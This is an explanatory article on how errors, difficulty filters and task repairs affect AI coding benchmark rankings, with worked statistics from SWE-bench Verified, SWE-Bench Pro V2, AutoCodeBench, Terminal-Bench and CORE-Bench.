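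A better test compares the correction with a random change of similar size. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) did this for a benchmark of truthfulness rather than coding. It removed question pairs that models could answer from superficial clues, leaving 476 of the 790 pairs. The new ranking of 14 models had a correlation of 0.915 with the original. The average for 50 random sets of 476 pairs was 0.961, but 8% of these sets had a lower correlation than the filtered set, so the filter's effect on the ranking was within the range of chance.

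Minxuan Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, made a similar comparison for SWE-bench Verified. Correcting the tests' errors reordered neighboring systems in the top ten no more than deleting a random sixth of each system's passes did.

If a program deleted each pass with a probability of one in six, a system with 380 passes would lose about 63, give or take 7. The gap between two such systems would typically change by about 10 tasks, enough to reorder many neighboring systems in the top 30.

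The same calculation applies to the leader that SWE-ABS moved to fifth place. It lost 83 of its 394 passes. At the average rejection rate of 19.8%, it would have lost 78, with a typical variation of about 8. Chance could explain the difference of 5, so the result doesn't show that the leader's solutions were less reliable than average.

The corrections may still be right. If an added test is fair, the leader did fail that task, and its corrected score on these 500 tasks should be lower. But the new order may not hold on other tasks of the same kind.

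The relaxation experiment doesn't clearly reverse any pair of submissions either. A statistically significant lead (more than 15 tasks between typical neighbors) could become an equally clear deficit only if the two submissions' gains differed by at least 32 tasks. The largest difference is 27, between GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent and JoyCode. JoyCode led by 14 tasks before the relaxation and trailed by 13 after it.

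Some pairs become easier to separate. Rovo Dev and EPAM's agent had both resolved 384 tasks, but Rovo Dev leads by 16 under the loosened tests. This lead is barely over the threshold, and a few such gaps will appear by chance among the 435 pairs that 30 submissions form.

A rank change is more credible if different corrections produce it. Warp, Rovo Dev, and Sonar's agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rise both when Aggarwal and Hu loosen tests and when Wang, Bianchi and colleagues drop all flagged tasks. EPAM's agent and the ACoder agent fall in both cases. But Harness AI's agent falls six places with the loosened tests and rises five without the flagged tasks. The two studies used the same solutions and probably flagged many of the same tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a result on new tasks would be.

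Even if a correction leaves a ranking unchanged, the original order may have been due to chance. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) tests agents on 98 steps in the development of seven open-source projects. According to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), its published results can't statistically distinguish any two of the top five models. If these models kept their order after a correction, that would therefore be weak evidence that the order is right.

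In the BIRD benchmark, systems translate questions into database queries. *SALUS* (2026) estimated that 37% of the items in BIRD's development set contain errors. With that many errors, the ranking on this set can't reliably distinguish the top system from the next 20.

Regrading also can't repair every fault in a leaderboard. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* describes four errors in the software that runs agents during evaluation. They affected scores and rankings on maintained leaderboards, although none came from the design of the benchmark. Better tests won't help if such an error cut a run short or kept the agent from using a tool, because the saved solution already reflects the error. The study proposes that maintainers publish the scores before and after every regrade, so readers can see which systems a correction affected.

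For tasks with a measurable result, Minxuan Hu recommends replacing pass or fail with a graded score. ALE-Bench, for example, scores programs as a contest would. Its top ten systems have different contest scores, but they tie if the grader only checks whether they beat the median human. In a new run of Terminal-Bench, models that tied on pass or fail differed more than tenfold on the quantity that the tests don't measure.

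## Removing items that are too easy

Benchmark builders need a measure of difficulty to remove the items that almost every system solves. The choice of measure affects which items the filter removes and which models it disadvantages.

### Ways to measure difficulty

The most direct measure of difficulty is the solve rate, the share of models (or of one model's repeated attempts) that succeed. But a task that is hard for one model may be easy for another. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), seven models attempted about 100 tasks written by expert engineers, and the per-task scores of the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42. Their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead on 8 and GPT-6 Astra ahead on 6. A filter based on one of these models would drop some tasks that are hard for the other. Difficulty rankings of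 SWE-bench Verified tasks agreed much more closely, but each ranking averaged the results of dozens of systems, which evens out differences between individual models.

Programmers' time estimates don't depend on any model, but they are rough. Some of the "15-minute" fixes in SWE-bench Verified took METR's engineers over an hour.

Contest problems come with a difficulty measure based on how people performed. The contest site Codeforces rates problems on the same scale as contestants, and a contestant has about an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own. The rating therefore plays the same role as the difficulty b in item response theory, with people as the test takers. But it reflects what is hard for people under time pressure, such as spotting a known trick, and a model may solve the problem easily if the trick appeared many times in its training data.

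Builders can also use structural features, such as the number of lines or files that the reference solution changes. These take almost no compute to measure and are the same for every model.

### How well structural features predict failure

Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, tested this on records of one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, running in the OpenHands scaffold. The records cover 45,769 issue-resolution tasks from 1,553 repositories, averaging nearly five attempts per task. The model solved 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt and never solved 32.5%.

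The researchers calculated 54 features of the reference solution, the repository and the issue text. They trained a predictor on 80% of the tasks and tested it on the rest. The predictor ranked a task the model had solved at least once as easier than one it had never solved 86.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It explained about 41% of the variation in the tasks' pass rates. Some of the remaining variation is chance, because the same model passed 17.7% of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others.

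Features of the reference solution alone ranked 84.6% of such pairs correctly, and features of the repository alone ranked 83.9%. The most informative features were the number of deleted lines, how many separate places the solution edits, and how far apart those places are. Features of the issue text ranked only 59.9% correctly, although they mattered more for tasks of medium difficulty. The issue-text features describe grammar, such as the number of pronouns per sentence. They don't measure whether the issue omits information a solver needs, so the result doesn't show that clear issues are unimportant.

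Predictions for a new project would probably be less accurate. Al-Haque and Johnson divided the data by task, and with about 29 tasks per repository, most repositories must appear in both the training and the test data. The predictor could identify a repository by its number of files and folders and learn how often the model had succeeded on its tasks. The results also come from a single model and scaffold and mostly from Python projects. Project size might matter less for an agent that searches large projects differently.

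A filter that prefers large fixes may also select unfair tasks along with hard ones, since flaws are more common in difficult items.

### Dropping what one model always solves

In *AutoCodeBench*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used language models to write 3,920 problems in 20 programming languages. To remove easy candidates, they had a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempt each problem ten times, and dropped the problems that the model solved every time. This removed 25.1% of the Python problems.

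The rule is lenient. If the small model has a 90% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the problem still has a 65% chance of staying in the benchmark (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The filter is also stricter in some languages than in others, because the small model fails even easy problems in its weaker languages. Chou and colleagues suggest this is one reason top models did so well on some rarer languages. Claude Opus 4 solved 80% of the problems in Elixir but only 40% of those in Python. But it also solved 75% of the problems in C#, a popular language, so the weak filter probably isn't the whole explanation. The researchers translated both the Elixir and the C# problems from other languages, which may have made them easier.

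*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule to a test of creative programming. It started with 196 Python problems from *AutoCodeBench*, which had already been through one difficulty filter, and dropped a new problem if GPT-4 solved it in all five attempts. Using fewer attempts makes the rule stricter. With five, a problem that GPT-4 solves 90% of the time has a 41% chance of staying.

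However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and most of the difficulty probably comes from how Wang, Nguyen and colleagues built the problems. For one part of the benchmark, a model bans a technique that the latest solution used, such as a particular operator, and a solver must then solve the problem without it. The bans accumulate until the solver fails.

Both rules also keep every impossible problem. People who checked the finished benchmarks judged 87.6% of the *AutoCodeBench* problems they examined to be valid, and 89.1% of those in *CreativeBench*. The best possible score may therefore be well below 100%.

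### Dropping both extremes

Some builders also remove items that are too hard. *OckBench* (2025), which measures how many words models need to reach an answer, drops questions that nearly all or almost no models solve. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tests a rule that keeps only tasks with a pass rate between 30% and 70%. Two models chosen at random get different results 50% of the time on a task that half of all models solve, but only 18% of the time on a task that 90% solve. The rule needs enough tasks in that range, and the science benchmark SciCode had only four.

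To make Lite, a smaller version of *AutoCodeBench*, Chou and colleagues removed the problems with fewer than two passes among all the models they had tested, then chose the 1,586 with the fewest passes from the rest. Although this selection favored hard problems, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 52.4% to 64.5%, because many problems that no model had solved were gone. The score of a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 11.2% to 10.8%, so the gap between the two models grew by more than 12 points.

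Because of this wider gap, Lite leaves out sound problems that could have measured the progress of later models. In the six languages that people checked, 33.1% of the problems were not solved by any tested model, but the checkers judged only 12.4% of all problems invalid. Even if all the invalid problems were unsolved, more than 60% of the unsolved problems were sound.

*ContextBench* tests whether agents find the code they need to resolve an issue. From the 3,100 tasks left after removing duplicates, it dropped tasks that most models solve, tasks whose results barely vary between models, and tasks that involve fewer than four separate pieces of code. It also gave priority to tasks that few or no agents on public leaderboards had solved. Favoring unsolved tasks conflicts with dropping those with little variation, because results don't vary at all on a task that no agent solves.

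This step left 1,500 tasks. The builders then read them and removed some that were large but trivial, such as renaming a variable in many files. Such a task would seem difficult if judged by an automatic count of edited files. The final benchmark has 1,136 tasks.

### SWE-bench Lite

Structural rules can also make a benchmark easier. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of SWE-bench for teams that want to save computing costs. According to the SWE-bench website, its builders removed items whose reference solution edits more than one file, makes more than three separate edits, or creates or deletes a file. They then drew 300 of the remaining items at random. The fixes in these items are small and confined to one file, and in Al-Haque and Johnson's data the agent did best on tasks of this kind.

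Other rules for Lite exclude items that are likely to be flawed, such as issues with images, links or fewer than 40 words, and items whose tests check error messages. Models therefore score higher on Lite partly because its items are easier and partly because they are fairer, as with SWE-bench Verified. The selection did not use any model's results, so no model is at a disadvantage from having been used to filter the items.

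### Why a filter can disadvantage related models

Suppose models A, B and C each solve 80 of 100 items. B is closely related to A and solves 78 of the items that A solves. C is unrelated and solves 70 of them. If the builders drop everything that A solves, 20 items remain. A scores 0% on these, B scores 10% and C scores 50%, although all three scored 80% on the full set. Real filters are usually less drastic, but any filter based on one model's successes tends to lower the scores of that model and related models more than those of unrelated models.

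Phang and colleagues measured the effect in 2021 on four sets of language-understanding questions, none of them about code. For each of 18 models, they fed the model's internal representations of the questions to many simple classifiers and removed the questions that most of the classifiers answered correctly. This gave 18 filtered versions of each set, and they tested all 18 models on every version.

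Stronger filter models generally produced harder sets and lower scores. In one set, MNLI, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full set. After the researchers filtered it with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The scores were then so close together that a few answers could change a model's rank, and the order depended heavily on the choice of filter.

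A model usually fell several places in the ranking, and never rose, when the filter used the same base model. Stronger filters also left more questions on which the human annotators had disagreed. Some of these may be truly difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabeled.

The numbers don't carry over directly to coding benchmarks, because the questions were multiple choice and the largest of these models had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. On very hard multiple-choice questions, all scores move towards the level of guessing. A random guess almost never passes a program's tests, so coding scores can keep falling towards zero, and different models' scores may stay further apart.

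### Evidence from AutoCodeBench

As Chou and colleagues applied their filters, they tracked five models on a sample of 3,600 problems in six languages. They first dropped the easy problems and then had DeepSeek-R1 reject problems whose tests didn't match the instruction.

| Model | Before filtering | After dropping easy problems | After the quality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
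| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 28.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 25.7% | 31.6% |
| o3 | 46.4% | 28.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 17.1% | 22.0% |

The gap between the highest and lowest of these scores grew from 11.5 to 14.5 points after difficulty filtering. The only change in rank was that o3 overtook DeepSeek-V3, which had led it by 0.7 points.

The scores suggest that DeepSeek-V3 lost ground to o3 because of something unusual about o3, rather than bias from the filter model, which comes from the same company as DeepSeek-V3. They imply that the filter removed at least 29% of the sample. If it removed exactly 29%, then DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini, which is unrelated to the filter model, had both solved nearly all the removed problems, while o3 had solved about 91% of them. DeepSeek-V3 therefore lost more easy points than o3 did, and Gemini lost just as many as DeepSeek-V3.

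Chou and colleagues deliberately chose a DeepSeek model as the filter. DeepSeek models also wrote the problems and checked their quality, which might give DeepSeek models an advantage, and the researchers hoped the difficulty filter would offset it. They consider the remaining bias minimal, but the table can't confirm this because they didn't repeat the process with an unrelated filter model.

The last column shows the value of looking for errors after selecting hard problems. Every model gained between 4.9 and 7.5 points when DeepSeek-R1 removed flawed problems, as one would expect if the difficulty filter had raised the share of flawed problems. Some of the gain may come from hard problems that DeepSeek-R1 rejected by mistake, and its own score rose the most.

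### Why SMART filtering left rankings intact

*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* used a more cautious rule on three sets of multiple-choice questions. It classed a question as easy only if seven models from different organizations all answered it correctly with more than 80% confidence. It removed a random 90% of these questions, along with near-duplicates and questions the models could answer from the options alone.

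The table shows how well the ranking of 29 models was preserved. Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite.

| Set | Questions before | Questions after | Removed | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 1,097 | 69% | 0.95 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 43% | 0.98 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 34% | 0.97 |

The 29 models form 406 pairs, so a tau of 0.95 means that about 10 pairs changed order, even though filtering removed more than two-thirds of ARC. Filtering also raised the correlation between ARC scores and people's preferences in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, from 0.78 to 0.85. The correlation barely changed for the other two sets.

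The requirement that all seven models agree explains much of the contrast with Phang and colleagues' results. Dropping a question that all seven answer correctly can't change the order of those seven, so it can affect only where the other 22 models rank. Filtering with a single model also removes questions that other models get wrong, and those questions do affect the ranking. The models also differed widely in ability. The 11 whose scores the paper lists range from 74% to 94% on ARC, and large gaps are harder to reverse than the small ones at the top of a coding leaderboard.

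According to the paper, filtering may raise the share of annotation errors. The researchers tried to find and remove questions with wrong stored answers, but the results weren't satisfactory.

### The Hard split of SWE-Bench Pro V2

After Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark was nearly saturated, with 11 systems scoring between 87.2% and 99.4% on its 642 tasks. The researchers therefore also report scores on a "Hard split" of 51 tasks. They started with the 54 tasks that at least two of five model families failed across runs, and experts removed 3. Scores on this split range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

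| System | All 642 tasks | Hard split |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

The Hard split shows a weakness in Gemini that is not visible in the overall score. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini solve about 576 and 579 of the 591 tasks outside the Hard split, but on the Hard split Astra solves 46 and Gemini only 30. Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly behind Gemini on the full set but far ahead on the Hard split.

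Slowness may explain part of Gemini's weakness. Of its 33 failures on the full set, 13 occurred in runs that reached the 50-minute limit, and hard tasks usually take longer. Choosing tasks partly by a system's own failures can also make that system look worse than it is, because some of those failures were bad luck. Scoring only new runs made after the selection would avoid this.

The Hard split is less suitable for the strongest systems. Astra fails 20 of the 642 tasks, but only 5 of these are in the split. Opus 5 fails 4 tasks, and 1 is in the split. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the split doesn't distinguish between the top four systems.

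One likely reason is that the instructions of 39 of the 51 tasks were edited in the final review, after the tasks had qualified. Some of the original failures may have happened because an instruction omitted a detail, and adding the detail makes such a task easier. Each task has a reference solution that passes and at least one successful run, so none is impossible. But the researchers would have to repeat the selection with the final instructions to know which tasks are still among the hardest.

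### Lower cost and little new information

The strongest argument for a difficulty filter is that a smaller benchmark takes less compute and labor. The Hard split contains 8% of the tasks, so testers can run it far more often than the full benchmark. It saves less than 92% of the compute, however, because agents work longer on tasks they fail. When Dan and colleagues compared three models in several scaffolds, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful one. A smaller set also gives builders more time to examine each item. The *ContextBench* annotators needed four months to mark the relevant code in their 1,136 tasks, and marking all 3,100 would have taken much longer.

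The argument that filtering separates strong systems is weaker than it looks from the scores. Astra leads Gemini by 31 percentage points on the Hard split and 2 on the full set, but these leads amount to 16 tasks and 13 tasks. Most of the difference in percentage points comes from dividing by 51 tasks instead of 642.

Scores on a small set are also less precise. The 95% Wilson interval is 79% to 96% for Astra's score of 46 out of 51, and 90% to almost 100% for Opus 5's score of 50 out of 51. These intervals overlap, so the 8-point gap could be due to chance. The gap between Astra and Gemini is too large to be due to chance.

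Scores on a hard subset can also mislead people choosing a model for everyday work. Claude Haiku 5.5 fails 82 of the 642 tasks, and 58 of these are outside the Hard split. A company with mostly routine tasks would care about those 58, since stronger systems complete nearly all of them. Dan and colleagues recommend keeping the full set for this kind of check. If a new version of an agent fails a task that all recent systems solve, something has probably gone wrong.

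### Safeguards

Builders can limit bias by using several unrelated filter models. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark outside coding, chose its hardest groups of tasks by the average score of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An average still lets one model's unusual failures influence the choice, whereas SMART's unanimity rule removes only items that every filter model solves. The unanimity rule removes more items when fewer models have to agree. With four randomly chosen models instead of seven, SMART filtering would have cut MMLU by about 50% instead of 43%.

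Filtering with more models doesn't solve the problem of flawed items. Phang and colleagues point out that questions annotators disagree about were overrepresented whichever model did the filtering. Builders therefore need to review the hard items for errors after selecting them, even if they already reviewed the whole pool. If they change an item's instructions or tests, they should measure its difficulty again.

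Anyone filtering a benchmark should also compare the selected items with the rest, because filtering for another property can change the difficulty. *RealSWE* (2026) chose 381 of 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro because their instructions contained all the kinds of information its experiment needed. Models had resolved 53.9% of the chosen tasks and 63.0% of the others, and the chosen tasks had larger fixes, averaging 134 changed lines against 94. Django supplied 22.5% of the excluded tasks, while no project supplied more than 12.3% of the chosen ones. The selection probably favored Pro, which has longer tasks and none from Django.

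Builders should publish scores on the full set next to those on the hard subset. If running the full set is too expensive, they can keep a random sample of the easy items, as SMART filtering does, and use it to estimate the full score. Suppose a benchmark has 600 easy and 400 hard items, and the builders keep 60 of the easy ones. A model that solves 59 of these 60 and 200 of the 400 hard items scores 56% on the smaller set. Counting each easy item ten times gives a full-set estimate of 790 out of 1,000, or 79%.

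## Repairing tasks instead of discarding them

A maintainer who finds a flaw in a task can often fix it instead of discarding the task. Suppose a task asks for a command that lists a user's files, and the hidden test requires alphabetical order, which the instruction doesn't mention. The maintainer can add "in alphabetical order" to the instruction or change the test to accept any order. If the flaw is in the environment, such as a missing library, the maintainer can fix that and leave the instruction and tests unchanged.

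Each choice affects the benchmark differently:

| Action | Number of tasks | Difficulty of the set | What the task measures | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the task | Falls | Usually falls, because flawed tasks tend to be hard | Nothing, so the benchmark covers less | Usable without the task |
| Rewrite the instruction | Same | Falls if the text adds details, rises if it removes hints | Work from a different description | Models must try again |
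| Change the tests | Same | Falls with looser tests, rises with stricter ones | The same request, with a different standard | Old solutions need regrading |
| Fix the environment or grading program | Same | Falls if the fault had blocked good solutions | The same as before | Regrading, or new attempts if the fault hampered the model |

### What discarding costs

Discarding a task is quick and does little harm when candidates are plentiful. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) presents a benchmark for 13 programming languages in which candidates are scarce, such as Kotlin, Scala and Swift. One model attempted each candidate, others judged whether the attempt or the task was at fault, and a repair agent revised the tests or clarified the instruction. The SWE-rebench V2 pipeline, which discards candidates with such flaws, would have kept only 68 of the finished benchmark's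 202 tasks.

Discarding tasks also changes the kind of task that remains. Dobrovolskii and colleagues cite an acknowledgment in the SWE-bench Multilingual release notes that requiring clear issues and unambiguous tests favors small code changes. Scale AI lists the removal of ambiguous issues as a fault of benchmarks that came before SWE-Bench Pro.

Wrongly flagging a sound task does less harm when flagged tasks are repaired instead of discarded. In a check on 65 tasks, the three model judges used for *Longtail-SWE* flagged 49 of the 51 that engineers considered defective, but also 7 of the 14 sound ones. Discarding every flagged task would therefore remove half of the sound tasks, while repairing them would keep those tasks in the benchmark after an unnecessary revision. The engineers' verdicts were also uncertain, since the two reviewers had at first agreed on only 40 of the 65 tasks, little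 better than chance.

The repair did not change the instruction in 63 of the released tasks, so Dobrovolskii and colleagues could regrade the same Claude Opus 5.5 solutions with the new tests. Of these solutions, 29.1% passed the old tests and 67.2% passed the new ones. The change in tests must account for the whole difference, but some of the newly accepted solutions may be wrong. The researchers studied models' attempts while revising the tests, so they may have fitted the tests to those attempts. Aggarwal and Hu avoided this risk by hiding the failed solutions.

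### Changing the instruction or the tests

When an instruction and its tests conflict, maintainers differ on which to change. Dan and colleagues, who repaired SWE-Bench Pro, edited instructions and left the hidden tests alone because they think weakening a test to fit an instruction changes what the benchmark measures. Buchanan and colleagues, who repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0, more often changed the tests. They argue that adding the grader's requirements to the instruction reveals part of the solution to the model, while making the test accept any correct solution keeps the task as hard as its author intended.

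For the list of files, either repair works. But suppose a web page loads slowly because it queries the database separately for each of 500 users, and the hidden test calls a function named `load_all_users_at_once`. Adding this name to the instruction would reveal the main idea of the fix. A test that counts database queries would keep the challenge and accept any function name.

Changing tests is risky because a test that is too loose passes incomplete fixes, as Aggarwal and Hu's control experiment showed. Maintainers who leave the tests alone avoid this problem, but they have to discard tasks whose tests are too flawed to use.

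### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues released SWE-Bench Pro V2 in October 2026, after several rounds of work on the 731 public tasks. An early automated audit flagged 387 tasks, and engineers revised them so that the instructions and tests matched. Two later audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers reviewed every flag, each working in a programming language they use professionally. They spent 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task. They required each instruction to state any behavior that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution achieves it.

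The audit's flags on 45 of the 200 tasks were wrong. For 26 of them, the flag was that the instruction gave away the solution, which is hard to judge because any detailed instruction rules out some approaches.

A final review then covered the whole benchmark. Altogether, the team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. The two later audits had not flagged 323 of the repaired tasks. The table counts each task once, under the defect that its main edit addressed.

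| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The grading setup or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

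The team discarded nearly all the tasks with insufficient tests because it had decided not to change tests. In one such task, the tests for a new cache cover only its error cases, so a cache that never stores anything passes. Better tests might have saved these tasks, but the engineers added only one check. The team also discarded six tasks for which no flag was confirmed, so even this careful process may have removed some sound tasks.

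Some repairs made a task harder. One instruction, for the email service Tutanota, told the model which block of code to update. The new version specifies only which error the program should report when decryption fails.

### The missing ".app" rule

A task from Vuls, a program that scans computers for security flaws, requires the model to list the applications installed on a Mac, which are folders whose names end in `.app`. One hidden test includes a folder called `Sample.app` whose name fields the program can't read, and passes only if the result is "Sample". The reference solution gets this result by removing the ending from the folder's name, but the original instruction didn't include this step. The instruction was to preserve names exactly as the system returns them, apart from surrounding spaces.

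In the audit, two of the four model-scaffold combinations used the folder's name and reported `Sample.app`. The model that judged the failed attempts attributed these failures to the task. Under the repaired instruction, systems must use the folder's name "with its .app extension removed" and leave unreadable fields empty. The hidden test stayed the same. No system had solved the original version, but all five systems that tried the repaired version solved it.

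The new sentence removes a guess but leaves most of the work to the model, which still has to find the applications and read their data.

### The blind check

Someone who has read the hidden tests may think a new instruction is clear only because they already know the answer. Dan and colleagues therefore gave each edited instruction to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. This engineer wrote a solution from the new text alone, and the team accepted the edit only if the solution passed the hidden tests. If the engineer on the Vuls task had still returned `Sample.app`, the team would have rejected the edit.

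A single success shows that the new text can be sufficient, but another engineer might still read it differently. If the text leaves open a choice that 70% of engineers would make as the tests expect, one blind check would miss this flaw 70% of the time, while three independent checks would all miss it about 34% of the time. The check also can't detect instructions that give away too much, because they make the task easier to pass.

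Another team released its own repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, and tested its edits with models instead of people. Tests with models are cheaper to repeat, but a model that memorized the original fix during training may pass even if the new instruction is unclear.

### Why 66% changed when about 30% were broken

Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 tasks, 66% of the benchmark. That is more than twice the share that OpenAI had estimated to be broken, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI looked for serious faults in the instructions and tests, while the 66% includes every task with a change to any of its own files.

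The 228 repairs to the grading setup or environment account for much of the difference. In 223 of them, the only task-specific changes were to grading files, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests. The other 5 added a fact about the environment, such as the lack of internet access, to the instruction. Some of these faults affected results, because running all of a project's tests could exhaust memory or the time limit.

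Three rows of the table correspond roughly to OpenAI's categories: unstated requirements, contradictions and insufficient tests. Together they contain 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark. OpenAI's agents had found 27% of tasks broken, and its engineers had found 34% broken. The two teams may have objected to different tasks, though, and some of the 190 had only small gaps. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another audit of the full set, in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable.

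### Better tasks or better models

Scores on V2 range from 87.2% to 99.4%, while the best score on the original benchmark was 80.3% at the time of OpenAI's audit in July 2026. Newer models are one of several causes of the 19-point rise in the best score. Claude Opus 5, which has the top score on V2, came out after the audit. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, July 24, 2026) reports that some of the model's largest gains over Claude Opus 4.8 were in agentic coding.

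Discarding tasks can't explain the whole rise. A system that scored 80.3% solved 587 of the 731 original tasks. Even if it had failed all 89 discarded tasks, removing them would raise its score only to 91.4%. Opus 5 solves 638 of the 642 tasks in V2, so at least 51 more successes must come from the repairs or from greater ability.

Some of the change in scores clearly comes from the repairs. Dan and colleagues examined 27 instruction repairs and found that every system tested on the original versions had failed 18 of those tasks. All the strongest systems now solve 15 of them. The old grading program also failed to install the hidden tests if a solution had edited one of the same files, so 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed whether or not the solution was right. This no longer happens. V2 also isolates the models and the grading more strictly, which tends to lower scores.

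Separating these causes requires running the same systems on both versions under the same conditions. Buchanan and colleagues did this with 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and version 2.1, in which they had repaired nearly a third of the tasks. According to the line they fitted to the results, an agent that scored 60% on version 2.0 would score about 64.5% on version 2.1.

Five of the repaired tasks accounted for 63% of the total change in pass rates. Agents had passed these tasks at most 15% of the time before the repairs, and passed them more than 50% of the time afterward. In one of them, polyglot-c-py, the agent has to write a program that is valid in both C and Python. Its pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after a change to the tests alone.

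The pass rate fell on 10 of the 28 repaired tasks. Most of these drops were small and may be due to chance, but the pass rate on a task called overfull-hbox fell from 53% to 37% because the old version's grader had accepted wrong outputs. A broken environment had left that grader without the correct answer.

Repairs also helped strong agents more than weak ones. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, and making a hard task fair doesn't help an agent that still can't solve it. The two weakest agents scored lower on the new version.

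### Flaws that appear only with strong agents

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that repair becomes more effective as a benchmark approaches saturation. They oppose "retire-and-replace", their term for swapping a saturated benchmark for a harder one. Their example is CORE-Bench Hard (unrelated to the code search benchmark CORE-Bench). In each of its 45 tasks, an agent gets the code and data of a scientific paper and must rerun the code and answer questions about the results.

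When the best agents came close to a perfect score on CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues searched the agents' logs with the help of language models. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks, and shortcuts in 20 that let an agent get the answer without reproducing the paper's results. Four tasks had both problems, so only 14 had neither. The researchers removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10, which left 39 in CORE-Bench v1.1.

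One task in the original set had passed the usual check for stable results, in which its builders ran the code three times and got the same answer. Later, several agents failed the task without any visible mistake, so the researchers ran the code twice more and found that the answer could vary. Weaker agents would not have revealed this, because they often failed to install the old software libraries that the papers' code needs and so never gave an answer.

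SWE-Bench Pro supports the same argument, since models' failed attempts exposed 39 flawed or suspicious tasks that the comparison of instructions and tests had missed. But a lack of strong agents doesn't excuse every late discovery. One CORE-Bench question asks for the highest value on a graph's axis, but the stored answer was the lowest, which anyone who had solved the task by hand would have noticed. A lack of strong agents wasn't always the obstacle to repairs either, since SWE-Bench Pro's maintainers did not reply when the LessWrong post's author reported the problems.

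CORE-Bench v1.1 is still saturated, with the best agent scoring 100% and the next four 97.4%, but the agents differ in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex costs about 60% less to run than GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting and gets the same score. Cost comparisons are useful only if the tasks are sound, so maintainers have a reason to repair a benchmark even when its scores no longer rank the best models.

### Continuous maintenance

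Some flaws arise only after a benchmark is released. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, changes to packages and web pages broke tasks. Buchanan and colleagues therefore propose maintaining a benchmark continuously, as developers maintain software.

In their workflow, one agent collects evidence from the task's files, earlier attempts and users' reports. A second agent diagnoses the defect and drafts a repair. A third challenges the diagnosis and runs the reference solution. The agents can only propose changes, and a maintainer decides whether to accept them.

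That decision matters because many of the flags are wrong or too minor to act on. The reported accuracy implies that the workflow flagged 35 Terminal-Bench tasks, of which 20 were among the 28 that the maintainers eventually repaired. This may overstate the workflow's accuracy, because it had helped to produce the list of repairs. In a separate trial, people reviewed 34 random tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks. They confirmed 12 of the workflow's 14 flags and found defects that it had missed, including a wrong reference answer.

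### Comparing scores between versions

Every repair makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, especially if the maintainers don't give the new version its own number. *SWE-bench_Pro-os*, the code repository for the original SWE-Bench Pro, lists new scripts for running some tasks in an entry for January. An entry for February lists the removal of several outdated tests, including some that required the year to be 2025. Scores from before and after these changes carry the same benchmark name.

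Different teams may also repair the same benchmark differently. The Chinese company Z.ai released its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0 before Terminal-Bench 2.1 came out. Z.ai reported that its environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%, a larger difference than many model updates produce. The two corrected versions fix 11 of the same tasks but use the same repair on only 4.

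Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases with a public record of every change. Each release would also store a fingerprint of each task, a short code that changes whenever someone edits the task's files. Readers can use the fingerprints to check that two scores refer to the same tasks, but to convert an old score into a new one, the maintainers have to test some of the same systems on both versions.

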